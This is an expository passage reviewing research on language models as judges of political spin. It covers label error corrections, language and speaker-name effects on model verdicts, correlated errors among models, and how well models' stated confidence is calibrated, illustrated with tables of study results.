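### Which corrections helped

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using a limited number of human labels to reduce these errors. Simply mixing human labels with the model's did little, and differences still appeared in 30 to 38% of the cases where none existed. Using just 100 human labels and none of the model's cut that rate to about 10%.

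Two statistical corrections, design-based supervised learning and confidence-driven inference, use the human sample to estimate the model's errors and adjust the result. Both greatly reduced false differences, and confidence-driven inference brought them down to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But the corrections also missed more real differences, raising the miss rate by up to 60 percentage points compared with mixing human and model labels without correction. On average, using 1,000 human labels and no model gave the lowest overall risk, about 20%. Using the human sample to pick the best model lowered the risk by only about 4 percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o.

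The comparison favored human labels, because the sample came from the same labels that defined the right answer. Even experienced annotators often disagree about spin, so a second panel would label some statements differently, and the real benefit of human labels would be smaller. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably make fewer errors, although in this study the gains shrank as models got larger.

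The journalist faces the same trade-off. If people label 50 statements from each ministry, the journalist will seldom report a gap that doesn't exist. But if the true rates of spin were 40% and 30%, the journalist would miss that difference about four times in five. With 500 labels per ministry, the journalist would detect it about nine times in ten.

Baumann and colleagues also recommend fixing the models, prompts and settings in advance and reporting the result for every combination, so that the journalist can't pick a convenient one. This doesn't remove errors that all the models share. If every model labels talk of threats as loaded, the defence ministry's statements about threats will get that label in every combination.

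### Changing the language

Most research on how language affects models' judgements has studied models that grade other models' answers. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) found that 10 to 14% of these verdicts flipped when the language changed, even though the prompts told the judge not to favour any language. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) tested four model judges in 27 languages. Writing the prompt in the target language instead of English raised some judges' scores and lowered others' on the same content, so averaging over the judges hid the effect.

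The largest political study, *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, November 2026), measures how neutral the models' own writing is. It doesn't test how they judge a politician's text, so it is only indirect evidence of how reliable they are as critics.

The researchers asked 11 models to write about 14 topics, such as immigration and climate change, in 16 languages. For each topic and language, each model wrote ten favourable passages, ten hostile ones and ten neutral ones. The researchers trained a small classifier to distinguish the model's favourable passages from its hostile ones, then used it to place the neutral passages on a line between the two. The average position of the neutral passages is the model's neutral point for that topic and language. Because the model's own passages set both ends of the line, the researchers didn't have to define neutrality themselves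 in languages such as Thai or Greek.

Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in the neutral point, topic alone for 26%, and the choice of model for 12%. No language leaned the same way on every topic. The shifts were similar across models, so switching to another model wouldn't remove them. But Amayuelas and colleagues translated their prompt phrases only once, so they can't fully separate the effect of a language from that of those particular translations.

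This systematic part made up only 12% of all the variation. The other 88% was variation between passages by the same model, in the same language and on the same topic. Amayuelas and colleagues attribute it to the wording of the prompts, since it persisted at temperature 0. But they estimate that the prompt can explain at most 45% of it. Much of the rest may be noise, because their classifier scores single passages less accurately than averages. Language clearly affects the models' average position, but it would not predict any single answer well.

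If a model's standard for neutral wording shifts with the language, its standard for loaded wording may shift too. Someone studying a Greek ministry could check this by giving the model one of the ministry's statements in Greek and asking about it once in Greek and once in English. Translating the statement too would confuse the test, because a translator might soften or sharpen the original.

### When several models agree

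Several models that agree with each other may not be giving independent opinions. In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 on a non-political task, which was to work out from 100 extracts of maths tutoring why a pupil had gone wrong. The models agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.76 to 0.78, but with the human reference labels at only 0.52 to 0.60. A stronger Gemini model with maximum reasoning matched the human labels no better, at 0.59.

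The models tended to report a gap in the pupil's understanding where the human raters didn't. A critic of rhetoric would make a similar mistake if it took a clumsy sentence as an attempt to mislead. The two human raters had agreed at only 0.59 before settling their differences, so some of the models' readings may have been defensible. All three models also worked from the same instructions and the same 17 examples, which could have led them to the same errors. Even so, Cohn and colleagues show that models can agree strongly with each other and much less with people.

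Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculated how much shared errors reduce the value of extra opinions. Their judges had to choose the better of two chatbot answers. If *n* judges have an average correlation of *r* between their errors, they carry about as much information as this many independent judges:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Hossain and colleagues made ten judges from five small open models by prompting each model in two ways. The correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21)). GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93% of the time, compared with 92% for the average member. On a second set of answers, about safety,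 the vote was right 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the average member. Using models from different companies did little to reduce shared errors, since their errors were about as closely correlated as those of models from one company.

Shared errors also make one model a less reliable check on another's critique. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that model judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer correct when it would have given the same one.

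Agreement among models still has some value. In Sobhy's study of French headlines, the models' labels matched the researchers' much more often when all three models agreed than when they were divided. But agreement among several models is weaker evidence than their number suggests.

In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) use measurement theory to distinguish random errors, which make a measure unreliable, from systematic errors, which make it invalid. Repeating the measurement exposes random errors, but systematic errors can recur identically each time. They also point out that agreement with people isn't a complete remedy, because the human judgements may be invalid too.

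Suppose ten models all label "released" a euphemism for "cut" in the agency's statement. Their verdicts are all based on the same three sentences and the same assumption that somebody held the 400 posts. If the posts were vacant, all ten verdicts are wrong about how much the word conceals. An eleventh model's verdict would probably depend on the same assumption, but a staffing list would show whether anyone held the posts.

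## Does a model know when its verdict is doubtful?

A user can ask the model how confident it is in each verdict. This requires no repeated runs or second model, and the user could use answers such as "85% confident" to decide which verdicts to check. These answers are useful only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 85% of the verdicts it gives with 85% confidence are right.

### Measuring the gap

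Researchers usually summarise calibration as expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort the verdicts into groups by confidence, find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share that were right, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |share rightᵦ − average confidenceᵦ|

Here *N* is the total number of verdicts and *n*ᵦ the number in group *b*. Take a model that gives 100 verdicts on press statements, 60 of them at 0.9 confidence and 40 at 0.6:

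| Confidence | Verdicts | Right | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 42 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 22 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.14. This model is overconfident in both groups, but a model that was underconfident by the same amounts would get the same ECE, because the formula uses only the size of each gap.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help users decide which verdicts to check. The model above was right 64 times in 100, so if it had given every verdict a confidence of 0.64, its ECE would have been zero, but no verdict would have stood out as doubtful. To be useful for checking, confidence has to be higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones. AUROC measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties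 counting as half. Confidence assigned at random would give about 0.5, and the model in the table scores only 0.58. Rechecking its 40 less confident verdicts would catch 18 of its 36 mistakes, compared with about 14 if the 40 were chosen at random.

### Three ways to get a number

The simplest way is to ask the model to state its confidence, which works with any chatbot.

Researchers can also read the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers, though providers often restrict access to them. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, note that for GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI returns probabilities for only the five most likely words or word pieces at each position, and none when the model reasons first. Anthropic returns none. Training a model for chat can also distort the probabilities. The paper cites OpenAI's figures for GPT-4, whose calibration error on multiple-choice exam questions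 rose from 0.007 to 0.074 after that training.

The third way is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often its answers agree, though a mistake it repeats will then look like certainty.

*Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (Wang, Deng and Yang, 2026) compared all three. Eight models scored texts from 0 to 100 on 14 qualities, including politeness, hate speech, argument quality and how strongly a sentence favours higher interest rates. None of the models was more capable than GPT-5-mini or DeepSeek-V3.2, and four were small enough to run locally. A score counted as right if it fell within a set distance of the human score, for example 10 points.

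| Source of the confidence | Average calibration error, by model |
|---|---|
| Stated by the model | 0.34 to 0.54 |
| Agreement across repeated answers (smaller sample) | 0.43 to 0.65 |
| Probability of the score the model wrote (four small models) | 0.18 to 0.23 |
| Probability of "true" when asked if its score was right (same four) | 0.36 to 0.69 |

Stated confidence was therefore off by 34 to 54 percentage points on average. Some of this error was underconfidence, which GPT-5-nano showed in its formality scores. The scoring rule may also exaggerate the problem. If a model rated every text 15 points higher than people did, it would rank the texts in the same order as they did, but every rating would be counted as wrong. This could partly explain why GPT-5-mini had a calibration error of 0.47 even though its scores followed the human ones more closely than any other model's.

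### Newer models and a different kind of task

Some newer models do far better when they choose a category instead of a number. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) asked 19 language models to label texts and state their confidence from 0 to 100. It compared the models with Jev, a "decision model" from TypeSafe. Jev returns a probability for each option on a fixed list instead of writing text.

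Over 15 tasks, Jev's median calibration error was 0.157, and 16 of the 19 language models did worse. Only Claude Opus 5 (0.066), Claude Fable 5.1 (0.073) and Claude Sonnet 5 (0.075) did better. GPT-5.6 Luna had the largest error, at 0.333. The OpenAI and Gemini models ran with little reasoning, so these may not be their best results.

The size of Claude's lead depends on how the verdicts are grouped. Models tend to state round numbers, so most of their verdicts fall into a few of the usual equal-width groups. When each group instead holds the same number of verdicts, the errors rise to 0.089 for Opus, 0.123 for Fable and 0.156 for Sonnet, while Jev's stays at 0.154. Only Opus and Fable are then clearly ahead of Jev.

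Denney and DiGiuseppe tested Jev again by repeating seven published political-science studies, comparing it with GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8-27B, a model with freely available weights. The tasks included labelling tweets, coding terrorist attacks and placing party manifestos. On all eight reading tasks where human coders had chosen categories, Luna's probabilities were worse calibrated than Jev's and separated right answers from wrong ones less well than Qwen's. Qwen's calibration was about as good as Jev's overall, better on some tasks and worse on others.

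Luna's probabilities were often extreme. When it had to pick the more right-wing of two parties from their names alone, 74% of its probabilities were below 0.01 or above 0.99, compared with 16% of Qwen's. But it was better calibrated than Jev on the terrorism task, where it wrote its probabilities in its reply. Wang and colleagues found the reverse for small models, whose stated confidence was worse than the probabilities behind their scores, so neither source of confidence is best for every model.

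### Which results carry over to spin?

None of these studies asked models to detect spin. The closest tasks in Ibrahim and Zaki's comparison concern persuasion, ideology and misinformation. The table compares the best-calibrated model with Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had the highest median F1.

| Task | Opus 5: F1 | Opus 5: calibration error | Gemini 3.8 Flash: F1 | Gemini 3.8 Flash: calibration error |
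|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion in single messages | 0.69 | 0.060 | 0.72 | 0.199 |
| Persuasion in conversations | 0.73 | 0.055 | 0.73 | 0.189 |
| Ideology of a statement | 0.60 | 0.135 | 0.63 | 0.259 |
| Ideology of a news article | 0.79 | 0.032 | 0.83 | 0.107 |
| Misinformation | 0.83 | 0.035 | 0.82 | 0.142 |

The two models label these texts about equally well, but Gemini's confidence is much further from its accuracy. A user therefore can't assume that a model with accurate verdicts also has reliable confidence.

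If judging spin is like these tasks, Opus 5's stated confidence would be a fair guide. But it might be more like the empathy task, on which every language model failed. The models had to judge whether a reply in a peer-support conversation explored the other person's feelings strongly, weakly or not at all. Opus 5 was right 39% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and its calibration error was 0.514. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Jev labelled most replies "not at all", including most of those the annotators had rated strong.

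The models seem to have used a different definition of the category from the annotators, and a model using the wrong definition can have high confidence in every answer. The same could easily happen with euphemism. GPT-4o seemed to count any emotionally charged term as a euphemism when it listed "carnage", and a model using that definition would have no reason to assign the word low confidence. Ibrahim and Zaki recommend checking confidence against a small set of human labels for each new concept, because success on one task was a poor predictor of success on the next.

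The task closest to detecting spin in Denney and DiGiuseppe's replications was deciding whether a tweet presented content moderation as a problem or as a solution, which is a simple form of framing. They scored models only on tweets where two trained coders had agreed. This gave each tweet a clear answer to score against, but it excluded the texts on which a good critic should be unsure.

### Correcting the confidence

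Much of a model's overconfidence is consistent across tasks and fairly easy to reduce. Ibrahim and Zaki used three pilot tasks to fit one number per model, which pulls all of that model's confidence values towards the middle by the same rule. On the other 15 tasks, the median error of Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 0.233 to 0.076, and that of Llama 4 Scout from 0.312 to 0.060. Opus 5, which had little to correct, got slightly worse. The rule keeps the verdicts in the same order of confidence, though, so it doesn't help the user find the mistakes within a task.

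More flexible corrections can look better than they are. Wang and colleagues tried two that cut errors of up to 0.70 to 0.04 or less, largely by moving every confidence value towards the model's average accuracy, so the result resembles the critic that gives every verdict a confidence of 0.64.

Their own remedy is to train a second model to estimate the confidence. Suppose GPT-5-nano gives a text a score of 72 with 70% confidence. The method turns this into a spread over ten score bands, with 70% on the band containing 72 and the other 30% shared among the remaining nine. It then trains BERT, a small and much older language model, on many such spreads and uses BERT's probabilities as the confidence. Over nine measures, the average calibration error fell from 0.403 to 0.228, but an error of 23 points is still too large for readers to rely on the stated confidence.

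### What good calibration buys

If a model's confidence were reliable, a newsroom or research team could accept its confident verdicts and have people review the rest. The next table shows how often models in Ibrahim and Zaki's comparison were at least 90% confident, and how often those confident verdicts were right. Each figure is the median across tasks.

| Model | Verdicts with at least 0.9 confidence | Share of those that were right |
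|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 19% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26% | 86% |
| Jev | 38% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 86% | 64% |

Fable's high confidence is somewhat informative, but it is rare, so people would still have to read about four texts in five. Accepting Luna's confident verdicts would save most of the reading, but more than a third of those verdicts would be wrong. Ibrahim and Zaki also calculated that if people labelled every text on which Jev was less than 90% confident, accuracy would reach 94% on the median task. People would have to label about 62% of the texts, though, and the calculation assumes that they never make a mistake. That assumption is much too optimistic for spin, because careful readers often disagree about what counts as spin.

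Even a rough confidence scale can separate good guesses from poor ones. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o guess from people's online posts whether they were Republicans or Democrats, and rate its confidence from 1 to 5. Its F1 was about 0.5, no better than chance, on the posts where it was least confident, and above 0.8 where it was most confident. This result may not carry over to judging whether a sentence is spin, because there is no definite fact to check the answer against, as there is with a person's party.

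Discarding doubtful verdicts is riskier than sending them to people. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5-nano judge whether sentences in the US central bank's minutes favoured higher or lower interest rates, then estimated how strongly the bank's stance followed inflation. Human labels gave a slope of 0.086, and the model's labels gave 0.048. Keeping only the labels with confidence above 90, which was meant to improve the data, lowered the slope further to 0.026. The human figure covers all the sentences, so part of this last drop may come from which sentences the filter kept rather than from wrong labels. Either way, someone tracking a ministry's use of spin over several years could get a misleading trend by counting only the confident verdicts.

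### When the readers themselves are split

All these calibration scores compare a verdict with a single reference label. When readers disagree, "90% confident" could mean several things, and the right percentage for the same verdict depends on which meaning is used.

Imagine many statements on which 60% of careful readers see spin and 40% don't, and a critic that always answers "spin". The right confidence depends on what the critic is trying to predict:

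| What counts as the right answer | Calibrated confidence |
|---|---|
| The opinion of one more reader | 0.60 |
| The majority of a panel of five | 0.68 |
| The majority of all such readers | 1.00 |

The second figure is the chance that at least three of five randomly chosen readers see spin. A critic that reports 0.9 is overconfident by the first two standards and underconfident by the third. Researchers who score a critic against a panel's majority are using the second standard. A user who wants to know whether a charge of spin is controversial needs the first.

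The available evidence suggests that a model's confidence is a poor predictor of human disagreement. On one task, politeness, Ibrahim and Zaki compared the stated confidence of six models with the spread of five annotators' scores for each text. If the models were less confident where people disagreed, the correlation would be clearly negative. The strongest correlation was a positive 0.14, for Opus 5, so Opus was if anything slightly more confident on the texts that divided people. Five scores give only a rough estimate of how much people disagree, which would weaken any real correlation. But Opus 5 was well calibrated on the same task, with an error of 0.046, so its confidence closely matched how often it agreed with the reference label while giving almost no indication of which texts people would disagree about.

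Output probabilities did no better in *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* (Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares the probability that Llama 3 gave each label with the share of annotators who had chosen it, then adds up the differences over all the labels. For example, if two of three annotators mark a phrase as loaded language and one marks it as name-calling, the shares are 0.67 and 0.33. A model that gives those labels probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01 is off by 0.31 and 0.32, a total distance of 0.63.

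The distances below are for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and zero means a perfect match. "Plain answers" treats each label the model chose as 1 and every other label as 0.

| Task | Llama 3's first probabilities | Llama 3's plain answers | BERT, trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Moral values | 1.85 | 1.07 | 0.43 |
| Emotions | 4.71 | 1.31 | 0.63 |

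On moral values and emotions, where a text could have several labels, the model's probabilities were further from the spread of human labels than its plain answers were. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the model producing one label at a time and putting nearly all the probability on that label, so even the label it is about to write next can have a probability near zero. Larger and more heavily trained versions concentrated their probabilities more. Llama 3 is an old model, and the human shares are rough because each text had only about three annotators. Still, BERT's results show that a model can learn from human labels to match their spread much more closely.

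This weakens the plan of sending doubtful verdicts to people. If a model reports the same confidence for disputed phrases as for obvious ones, the disputed ones may never reach a human reader. Disagreement between models may be a better warning, since Nakamura and colleagues found more of it on the texts that divided people. If several models disagree about whether "released" is a euphemism, readers may well disagree too, even if each model reports 90% confidence.

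## Does the verdict depend on who is speaking?

A press release normally carries its author's name, so a model evaluating the release usually sees who wrote it. If the model judges the same sentences more harshly under one minister's name than under another's, it is partly judging the minister. A paired-text test that changes only the name can detect this.

In the experiments below, models were asked what stance a statement takes, whether they agree with it, how strong an argument is, or how to analyse an attack. None were asked to find spin, so the results show that a name can change a model's judgement, but not how much it would affect a verdict that something is spin.

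### A party's name on the same sentence

The oldest of these experiments repeats one done on people. In 2018 the political scientists Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik and Thomas Meyer asked ten coders to rate the stance of 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos as positive, negative or neutral (or unclear). The researchers had first removed every sign of the party, then added a party name at random or left it out. For example, either "we Greens" or "we Social Democrats" might "stand for a modern and objective immigration policy". Coders rated statements more positively with the Green label and more negatively with the label of the radical-right Freedom Party (FPÖ). The labels of the centre-left Social Democrats (SPÖ) and the centre-right People's Party (ÖVP) had no effect.

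Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, repeated the test with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, all now old. Each model labelled every statement ten times under each of the five conditions. The table shows the average share of each answer, calculated from the published estimates and rounded.

| Party label | Positive | Neutral or unclear | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
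| None | 42% | 26% | 33% |
| Greens | 56% | 23% | 22% |
| SPÖ | 48% | 25% | 27% |
| ÖVP | 40% | 26% | 35% |
| FPÖ | 26% | 24% | 50% |

The Green label raised the models' positive codings by 13.9 percentage points, and the FPÖ label raised their negative codings by 17.2. The SPÖ label, which had not affected people's codings, raised the models' positive codings by 6.7 points. The ÖVP label had a slight effect in the opposite direction, but it is statistically significant only when the analysis accounts for differences between statements.

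Vallejo Vera and Driggers also conclude that labels sway models more than people, which is less certain. They compare rises in positive codings under the Green label, which were 22 points among the human coders and 45.6 points among the models. But the 45.6 is for a typical statement, which the models would call neutral about three times in four without a label, so a label had plenty of room to change the answer. The models' average rise over all statements is the 13.9 points given above, which is lower than the human figure.

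Asking a model the same question repeatedly wouldn't have exposed the label's effect, because agreement between a model's own ten runs (alpha) was mostly above 0.8 whatever the label, and close to 1 for the Llama models. Agreement between the four models averaged only about 0.61 and was lowest under the FPÖ label. GPT-4o also agreed with the human coders much more on statements labelled SPÖ (0.68) than on those labelled FPÖ (0.37).

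Later tests with other models had similar results. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) attributed the same parliamentary motions to different parties in three countries. Party names could raise or lower the models' support for a motion, but the negative effects were stronger and more consistent. GPT-4o-mini was especially negative about right-wing parties in all three countries. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025), models read more negative sentiment into sentences that named right-wing and far-right politicians. The effect was stronger in larger models.

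Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, judge 1,075 posts by Spanish party leaders while playing 791 invented people. Each post was shown with no name and under each of three leaders' names. On a scale from −1 to 1, adding a name lowered average support for the same text by 0.10 for the centre-left Pedro Sánchez and the centre-right Alberto Núñez Feijóo, and by 0.19 for Santiago Abascal of the radical-right VOX. Because the model was playing particular people, these figures partly reflect how it expects such people to react. Whether models treat left-wing and right-wing wording alike when nobody is named is a separate question.

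### An author's nationality

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's agreement with a statement depends on the stated author's nationality and on whether that author is said to be human. Four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral Large) wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 topics, from mask rules to the war in Gaza. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, giving 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no author, and the other nine attributed the statement, truly or falsely, to one of the four models, an unspecified language model, a person, or a person from France, the United States or China.

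When no author was given, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of writer and rater. This is somewhat expected, since the models were rating positions that they or similar models had called right. Ratings fell when the text was attributed to "a person from China", by an average of 6.2 points for DeepSeek Reasoner, itself a Chinese model. The fall was larger on politics and international relations. Attributing a text to an unspecified language model hardly changed the ratings.

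| Model | Chinese author, politics and international relations | Language model as author, all topics |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −24.4 points | −0.5 |
| Grok 2 | −14.2 | −0.3 |
| Mistral Large | −4.5 (not significant) | −0.9 |
| o3-mini | −2.6 | +0.6 |

Some individual cases showed larger shifts. DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% when the author was described only as "a person" to 0% when the person was from China. The model's stated reason was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. Grok 2's agreement with a call for universal, publicly funded healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the author was from the United States, on the grounds that the proposal didn't fit the American system.

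Germani and Spitale call the main result an anti-Chinese bias, but they trace it to what models expect people from a country to believe. The differences across topics support that explanation: they saw no such effect on environmental topics, and attributing a text on Gaza to a Chinese author slightly raised DeepSeek's agreement. Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, also thinks their examples suggest that models react to how well a position fits its source.

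Loi then summarises his own preregistered test, meaning that he had publicly registered the plan beforehand. He put six fixed arguments under different organisations' names and asked several models to rate each argument's strength from 0 to 1, in separate conversations. GPT-6 Sol gave two opposing arguments about US AI policy these average scores:

| Argument based on | Under CODEPINK, an anti-war group | Under College Republicans |
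|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Civil rights | 0.74 | 0.72 |

Only the argument that an anti-war group would be unlikely to make scored lower under CODEPINK's name than under College Republicans'. A general dislike of CODEPINK would have lowered both of its scores. The gaps for Claude Sonnet 5, another recent model, also depended on the text, while those for GPT-4o and Jev, the decision model, were small. Loi attributed every argument to a group, so the test can't show whether Sol marked CODEPINK down or College Republicans up.

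A critic with the same habit might find a statement suspicious mainly because it came from an unexpected speaker. For example, it might search harder for spin when a left-wing minister defends job cuts than when a right-wing minister defends them in the same words.

### The same attack by either side

*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) swapped the countries in descriptions of possible crimes under international law. In one scenario, Russian forces drop a 2,000-pound bomb on an apartment building to hit a single suspected militant and kill 106 Ukrainian civilians. The other version swaps the two countries and changes nothing else. A model had to classify the act legally, rate its severity, defend the attacker, or argue for the side attacked.

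Seven models with publicly available weights each answered 800 such pairs. In 600 pairs, the two countries were in conflict or political tension. The other 200 were controls, with invented countries such as Estrygon and Barataria or real ones without a recent conflict, such as France and Germany. The models have learned nothing about wars between the invented countries, so differences in their answers to those pairs mostly reflect ordinary inconsistency.

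Claude Opus 4.5 acted as judge. It compared the two answers in each pair and scored the difference in treatment from 0 to 3 on five dimensions, for a total of up to 15:

| Dimension | What the judge compares |
|---|---|
| Framing | Loaded or neutral words, such as "collateral damage" or "civilian casualties" |
| Severity | How serious the act sounds, including hedges such as "may constitute" |
| Argument | The number and depth of arguments for each side |
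| Normative reasoning | Which legal standards the answer applies |
| Attribution | Whether the answer says who was responsible |

Every model treated the rival countries less evenly than the controls. The last two columns give the share of rival-country pairs in which a model fully refused only one version of the task, or rejected the premise of only one version, for example by saying the events never happened.

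| Model | Rival countries | Controls | Refused one version | Rejected one premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.95 | 2.45 | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.87 | 2.23 | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.53 | 3.75 | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 3.78 | 2.90 | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 4.95 | 3.63 | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.16 | 2.43 | 12.2% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 4.96 | 2.85 | 18.0% | 22.3% |

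Most of each score appears even when the countries stay the same. When Abboud and colleagues only reworded the opening line of the prompt, the judge scored the average difference at 2.54 on a sample of the rival-country items. Swapping the countries gave 3.78 on the same items. The names therefore added about 1.2 points, compared with about 0.6 on the control items.

In six of the seven models, framing rose more from controls to rivals than any of the other four dimensions did. Framing is also the dimension closest to spin. A model that writes "collateral damage" about one country and "civilian casualties" about the other is using a euphemism selectively, and it may be just as selective about which country's euphemisms it detects.

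One-sided refusals make the ranking harder to interpret. GPT-OSS-120B refused about a fifth of the rival-country prompts, but it usually refused both versions, which kept its score low without helping the user. The Qwen models often analysed one version and disputed the other. Excluding every pair in which Qwen3.5-122B rejected a premise lowers its score from 4.96 to 3.27, not far above its score on the controls.

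### Checking the judge

The judge is also a language model, and it could itself be biased about Russia or China. Abboud and colleagues therefore used GLM-4.7, from a different developer, to rescore everything. GLM-4.7's scores showed larger differences for every model, by 1.5 to 2.2 points for rival countries, but ranked the models in almost the same order. They led to the same conclusion in 19 of the 21 comparisons.

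They also replaced the countries' names with "Country X" and "Country Y" in 1,050 pairs and removed clues such as capitals and leaders. Claude could then identify both countries in only about 10% of the rival pairs. Its scores for those pairs fell by 0.25 points, compared with 0.05 for the invented countries. Knowing the names therefore accounts for about 0.2 points, less than half of the smallest gap between rivals and controls.

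Finally, two annotators scored 50 pairs without seeing the model judges' answers. They agreed well with each other, with a kappa of 0.75 when near misses get partial credit. Claude's agreement with them was only 0.50, but half of the pairs were chosen because the two model judges disagreed about them most. On the other half, drawn at random, Claude's agreement with the annotators was 0.69, and their agreement with each other was 0.81.

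These checks support the overall scores better than they support claims about which country the models favour. Claude judged that South Korea came off better than North Korea in 84% of the pairs where it picked either, but in 65% when it couldn't see the names. For the United States against China, the share fell from 79% to 54%. Each figure rests on only about 30 pairs. Abboud and colleagues can't tell whether the names brought out Claude's prejudice or its useful knowledge about the world.

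### What models believe about countries

A speaker's name changes a model's verdict because of what the model has learned about that speaker. Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues (2025), in *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom*, measured one such belief without giving models any text to judge. They asked six models 117 survey questions about press freedom in 180 countries and compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' expert index, which runs from 0 to 100.

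All six models rated most countries as less free than the experts did, and they underrated free countries more than unfree ones. After adjusting for how harshly each model rated countries in general, five of them rated their developer's home country significantly higher. The difference was 11.5 points for DeepSeek and 9.2 for Qwen (China), 9.5 for Gemini and 8.1 for ChatGPT (the United States), and 1.9 for Falcon (the United Arab Emirates). Mistral showed no clear preference for France. Because of the adjustment, a model could favour its home country and still rate it as less free than the experts did.

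The published formula adjusts only for a model's average harshness. China is near the bottom of the index, where models were generally less harsh, so part of the Chinese models' bonus may not come from favoring their own country. But this can't explain DeepSeek's whole result. DeepSeek rated China nearly 20 points above the index, while its general pattern would put no country more than about four points above.

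Loaiza and colleagues ran the study in early 2025, so newer models may answer differently, and they didn't have the models judge any government's statements. But a model that overrates press freedom in one country would probably accept too readily that government's claim that its media are free.

### Is the speaker's identity evidence?

A defender of the models could reply that careful human critics also consider who is speaking. If an agency promised last year to "support every colleague" and then dismissed 200 of them, a reader who remembers this has good reason to distrust the same promise now. Vallejo Vera and Driggers accept that party labels can make a model's codings more valid if its prior knowledge is correct. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) provides a little evidence of such a benefit. GPT-4 and Gemini were slightly better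 at telling true political statements from false ones when the prompt named the speaker, though naming the party gave uneven results.

Loi defends, on principle, considering who is speaking when judging a claim. The author of a proof doesn't matter if the reader can check it, but people have to take many political claims partly on trust, so it matters who is speaking and how the claim affects them. A tobacco executive who admits that smoking is harmful is more convincing than a health campaigner who says the same, because the executive has something to lose.

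Knowing who is speaking can make a critic right more often, but it can also lead to false accusations. Suppose that two agencies use the phrase "a more agile footing" equally often. Agency A is hiding compulsory redundancies in 60% of its uses, and agency B in 20%. A critic who can't see the agency's name does best by always answering "nothing hidden", which is right 60% of the time. A critic who knows the agencies' records will answer "hidden" for A and "nothing hidden" for B, and be right 70% of the time. But this critic wrongly accuses A in the 40% of its uses that hide nothing, and misses every case where B is hiding redundancies.

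The second critic has made a reasonable guess about what the phrase conceals but has learned nothing new about the phrase. "Released" is a milder word than "cut" whichever party runs the agency, and "difficult choices have been made" leaves out who made them. A verdict on the wording should therefore stay the same when the name changes, though a verdict on what the agency is hiding, or whether it means to mislead, may reasonably change because that depends on facts about the agency.

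The boundary isn't perfectly sharp, because a speaker's role can settle what a word means. When a prison service announces that 400 people will be released by March, "released" plainly means freed from prison. A speaker's party or nationality seldom changes a word's meaning this way.

### Which results hold up

The Austrian experiment is the weakest evidence of unfairness. "A modern and objective immigration policy" gives almost no indication of whether the author wants more immigration or less. The party's name is a sensible clue to what the author wants, and the models used it in the expected direction. Relying on the name becomes a mistake when someone uses the codings to find out where the parties stand, because the codings already reflect the parties' reputations. Likewise, if a model marks a phrase as loaded because the FPÖ said it, a count of loaded phrases can't show that the FPÖ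 uses more loaded language.

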